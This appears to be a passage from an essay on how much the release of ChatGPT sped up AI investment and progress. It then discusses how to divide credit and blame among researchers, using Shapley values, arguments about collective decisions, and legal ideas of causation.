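Google and Microsoft reacted quickly to ChatGPT. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Microsoft announced a large new investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and presented its Bing chatbot on 7 February, one day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind.

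ChatGPT clearly affected when Google released a chatbot. Its effect on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is harder to establish. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that the two companies were in advanced talks about a further investment, so Microsoft already wanted a deal, though ChatGPT might have made it larger or faster.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* gives some support to Habryka's figures. It counted about $96 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2023, close to his guess of $100 billion for new companies. Total investment was lower than in 2022, but investment in generative AI (AI that writes text or makes pictures), which ChatGPT had made famous, rose by about $22 billion to $25.2 billion, an almost eightfold increase. If ChatGPT caused just under half of that rise, Habryka's $10 billion would be right even if Google's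 spending had not changed.

The large companies' capital spending, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, rose later and by far more. The table shows the combined spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The earlier figures are rough totals from the companies' accounts, and they vary depending on how leases are counted.

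| Year | Capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About $150 billion |
| 2023 | About $150 billion |
| 2024 | About $230 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion |
| 2026 | $725 billion (planned) |

In the first full year after ChatGPT, the four companies' total spending hardly changed, but they were buying different things. Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from $15 billion in its financial year ending in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next, and the four companies were among its biggest customers. They could pay for more AI chips by spending less on ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. This fits Habryka's expectation that much of the extra investment would come from companies redirecting their own money.

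The four companies plan to spend $575 billion more in 2026 than they did in 2023. If ChatGPT were responsible for even 2 per cent of that increase, its effect in that one year would exceed Habryka's whole estimate of $10 billion. But by 2026 the companies had many other reasons to spend. They had seen GPT-4 and its successors, their competitors were also building, and customers were paying large sums for AI. ChatGPT contributed to some of these reasons and had little to do with others.

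Capabilities have also improved faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best model's score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024, from 8 points a year before then to roughly 15. In those 20 months the best models made progress that would have taken 38 months at the old rate, a gain of a year and a half.

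This allows a rough check on the guesses made in 2023. Suppose AGI arrives sooner by however much time companies had gained by the end of 2025. Christiano's upper figure of four weeks is then right if ChatGPT's release caused about 9 per cent of the speed-up, and Habryka's range is right if it caused between 18 and 33 per cent. Neither share is absurd. Christiano's lowest figure, one week, is right only if the release caused about 2 per cent, which seems too small a share for the event that persuaded so many companies to compete.

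None of this evidence separates ChatGPT's effect from that of other causes. The faster progress began 17 months after the release, and in September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. ChatGPT's success helped pay for that research, but OpenAI might have done it anyway. To isolate the effect of the release, we would need to compare against a similar industry in which nobody had heard of ChatGPT, and by the spring of 2023 there wasn't one. An effect of a few weeks to a few months is plausible given the figures, but they don't show that it happened.

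### When two teams could each have done it

Even if we knew how much sooner a chatbot arrived, we would still have to decide who was responsible, which is difficult when several teams could have built it.

Suppose two teams, A and B, are staffed by people who care about alignment. If nobody stops them, A will finish a chatbot now and B will finish one in 4 months. An outside team with no interest in alignment will finish one in 18 months. The numbers are invented.

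| Teams that don't build a chatbot | When the first chatbot arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Now | 0 months |
| A | Month 4 | 4 months |
| B | Now | 0 months |
| A and B | Month 18 | 18 months |

A's counterfactual impact is 4 months and B's is zero, but together the two teams brought the chatbot forward by 18 months. If we credit each team only with the delay its absence alone would have caused, 14 of those months are credited to neither.

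In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such totals. A team's Shapley value is the average number of months it adds when the teams join one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 18 months | 0 months |
| B, then A | 4 months | 14 months |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11 months | 7 months |

A simpler calculation gives the same 11 and 7. Either team could have supplied 14 of the months by itself, so each gets 7. Only A could have supplied the other 4, so A gets those too, for a total of 11. The shares always add up to the whole effect, and two teams that could have done exactly the same things get the same share.

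A weakness of the method is that the shares depend on how one counts the contributors. Suppose A's chatbot needs both a group that trains the base model and a group that applies RLHF, and neither can build it alone. If the two groups are counted separately, there are three contributors instead of two, and each of A's groups gets 4⅓ months while B gets 9⅓. A's total falls from 11 months to 8⅔, even though the teams and the chatbot are the same. Anyone who wants alignment researchers to have a smaller or larger share can look for a list of contributors that produces it.

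We would also need to know what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved. Ten contributors can form 1,024 combinations, including the empty one, and we have seen the result of only one. We therefore can't use the Shapley value to work out what percentage of ChatGPT belongs to Christiano or Amodei. It is mainly useful for showing what goes wrong when everyone calculates their own effect while treating everybody else's behaviour as fixed.

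### "Someone else would have done it"

Members of team A could argue that if they stopped, team B would build the chatbot anyway, and they would be right. Members of B could say the same about A with even more justification, since stopping B alone changes nothing. If both teams accept this argument and keep working, the chatbot arrives 18 months early, and everyone involved has a true reason to think their own part was small.

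The argument that someone else would have done the work is much stronger when that person is an outsider. Suppose the outside team needs only 6 months. Stopping both A and B then delays the result by 6 months instead of 18, and their Shapley values fall to 5 and 1. A researcher who uses this excuse should therefore be able to name the other people who would do the work, and show that they don't share the researcher's aims and wouldn't have listened to the same objections. This was hard to do for RLHF in 2022. It had been easier for language models of 10 or 20 billion parameters, which Nvidia, Microsoft and Google built for ordinary commercial reasons.

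In *What just happened?*, Ngo suggests that people should assume they are choosing on behalf of many others as well as themselves, partly because others may copy them or may reason the same way and reach the same decision on their own. He also thinks underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, because people who underestimate it are by definition doing more than they think.

His advice matters to team A to the extent that its decision would change B's. Let p be the probability that B stops if A does. The delay A should expect from stopping is then

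4 × (1 − p) + 18 × p = 4 + 14p months

which is 4 months if B will certainly carry on, 11 if there is an even chance that B will stop, and 18 if B is sure to follow. (At even odds the result equals A's Shapley value, but only by coincidence. The formula helps A decide what to do, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit for what both teams did.)

One commenter on the essay thought that Ngo had overestimated how closely people's decisions are connected, and that people can nearly always rely on ordinary reasoning about the effects of their own actions. In the example, this would mean that p is small. Competing companies do often ignore each other's restraint. But researchers who read the same forum, change jobs between the same three companies and justify their work with the same arguments are more closely connected than most competitors, and they could have raised p by talking to each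 other. A public agreement that each side could check would have raised it further.

Another reader noticed that Ngo's advice can support the opposite conclusion. One commenter also chose on behalf of a whole group, but thought it would have been worse if everyone worried about extinction had stayed out of the industry. Following the advice means counting the group's whole effect, but people still have to judge whether that effect is good.

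### Credit for holding back

The same arithmetic explains why restraint earns so little recognition. If only B holds back, nothing changes, because A still builds the chatbot. If A is the one that holds back, B releases it 4 months after A would have and becomes famous for it. Anthropic was in roughly A's position when it kept its assistant private in 2022.

A count of months doesn't include everything Anthropic gave up by not releasing its chatbot first. A commenter on *What just happened?* suggested that if it had, the commenter's grandmother would probably be using Claude today instead of ChatGPT, and politicians would pay more attention to Anthropic. The commenter called the decision one of the most consequential in the history of AI safety. It may have affected which company leads the industry more than how soon AGI arrives.

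Another commenter had urged EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise step-by-step reasoning, the discovery that Janus held back. In retrospect, the commenter wasn't sure that this had made any difference or would be worth doing again. Google researchers published the method in January 2022.

Somebody proposed that people who withhold an idea should post a coded fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing at the time but lets them prove later that they had it. One objection was that a convincing version of an idea can take a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments, which is too much work for an idea they don't intend to use. Another was that having an idea is usually a small part of making it succeed, so the fingerprint might prove very little.

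Another suggestion was to give people negative credit for the harm they do, much as a government might tax pollution. The person who suggested it wanted someone to quantify the harm done by speeding up the race. Christiano and Habryka's exchange is still the closest anyone has come, but they only estimated the speedup in weeks. To estimate the harm, they would also have had to agree on how much more dangerous each lost week makes AI.

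### From credit to blame

A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. A driver who hits a child running into the road has caused an injury whether the driver was racing or keeping to the speed limit, but we judge the two cases differently.

People can also deserve blame when their counterfactual impact is zero. In 1920 the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a case in which a fire started by a railway had probably merged with other fires before burning a man's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire had played a substantial part in the damage, even if the other fires would have burned the property anyway. Otherwise, two people who each started a fire big enough to destroy a house could both escape liability by arguing that the other's fire would have destroyed it. Under this rule, Team B could not defend itself just by saying that Team A would have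 built the chatbot.

Blame depends much more than causation does on what people could have known, and what they could have known changed from year to year. In 2017 a commercial chatbot trained with RLHF was a remote prospect. By early 2022, anyone who read OpenAI's InstructGPT results could see that the method was commercially valuable. The people who decided to turn it into a product therefore had more warning than those who invented it. Christiano had left OpenAI by then and took no part in that decision.

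Hardly anyone foresaw how large the effect would be. Even Habryka, the method's best-known critic, who had thought a great success quite possible, raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when it reached 100 million users, because he hadn't expected anything so extreme. So we can't fairly blame the method's developers for failing to predict the exact scale. But they could have foreseen the direction, and anyone who believes that faster progress could end in catastrophe has reason to take even a modest chance of it seriously.

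Good intentions can also bring people more blame. Ngo writes that he holds alignment researchers to account because he thinks they consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any comparable group. He assumes that most other AI researchers mainly follow the incentives around them. By this standard, a researcher who never mentions the risks is blamed less than one who worries about them in public, so a movement that applies it gives people a reason to keep their worries to themselves.

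A better argument for the stricter standard is that alignment researchers at the companies asked for donations, recruits and trust on the grounds that they were making AI safer, so it is fair to ask whether they were. This argument applies more strongly to the leaders who made such promises than to a junior engineer who believed them.

Ngo now thinks the early work on RLHF may have been a reasonable bet at the time. If so, the researchers deserve less blame, although their work sped AI up by the same amount either way. Later decisions can't be excused in the same way, because by February 2023 everyone at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen what a good chatbot could do to the industry. All three companies went on to release new ones.
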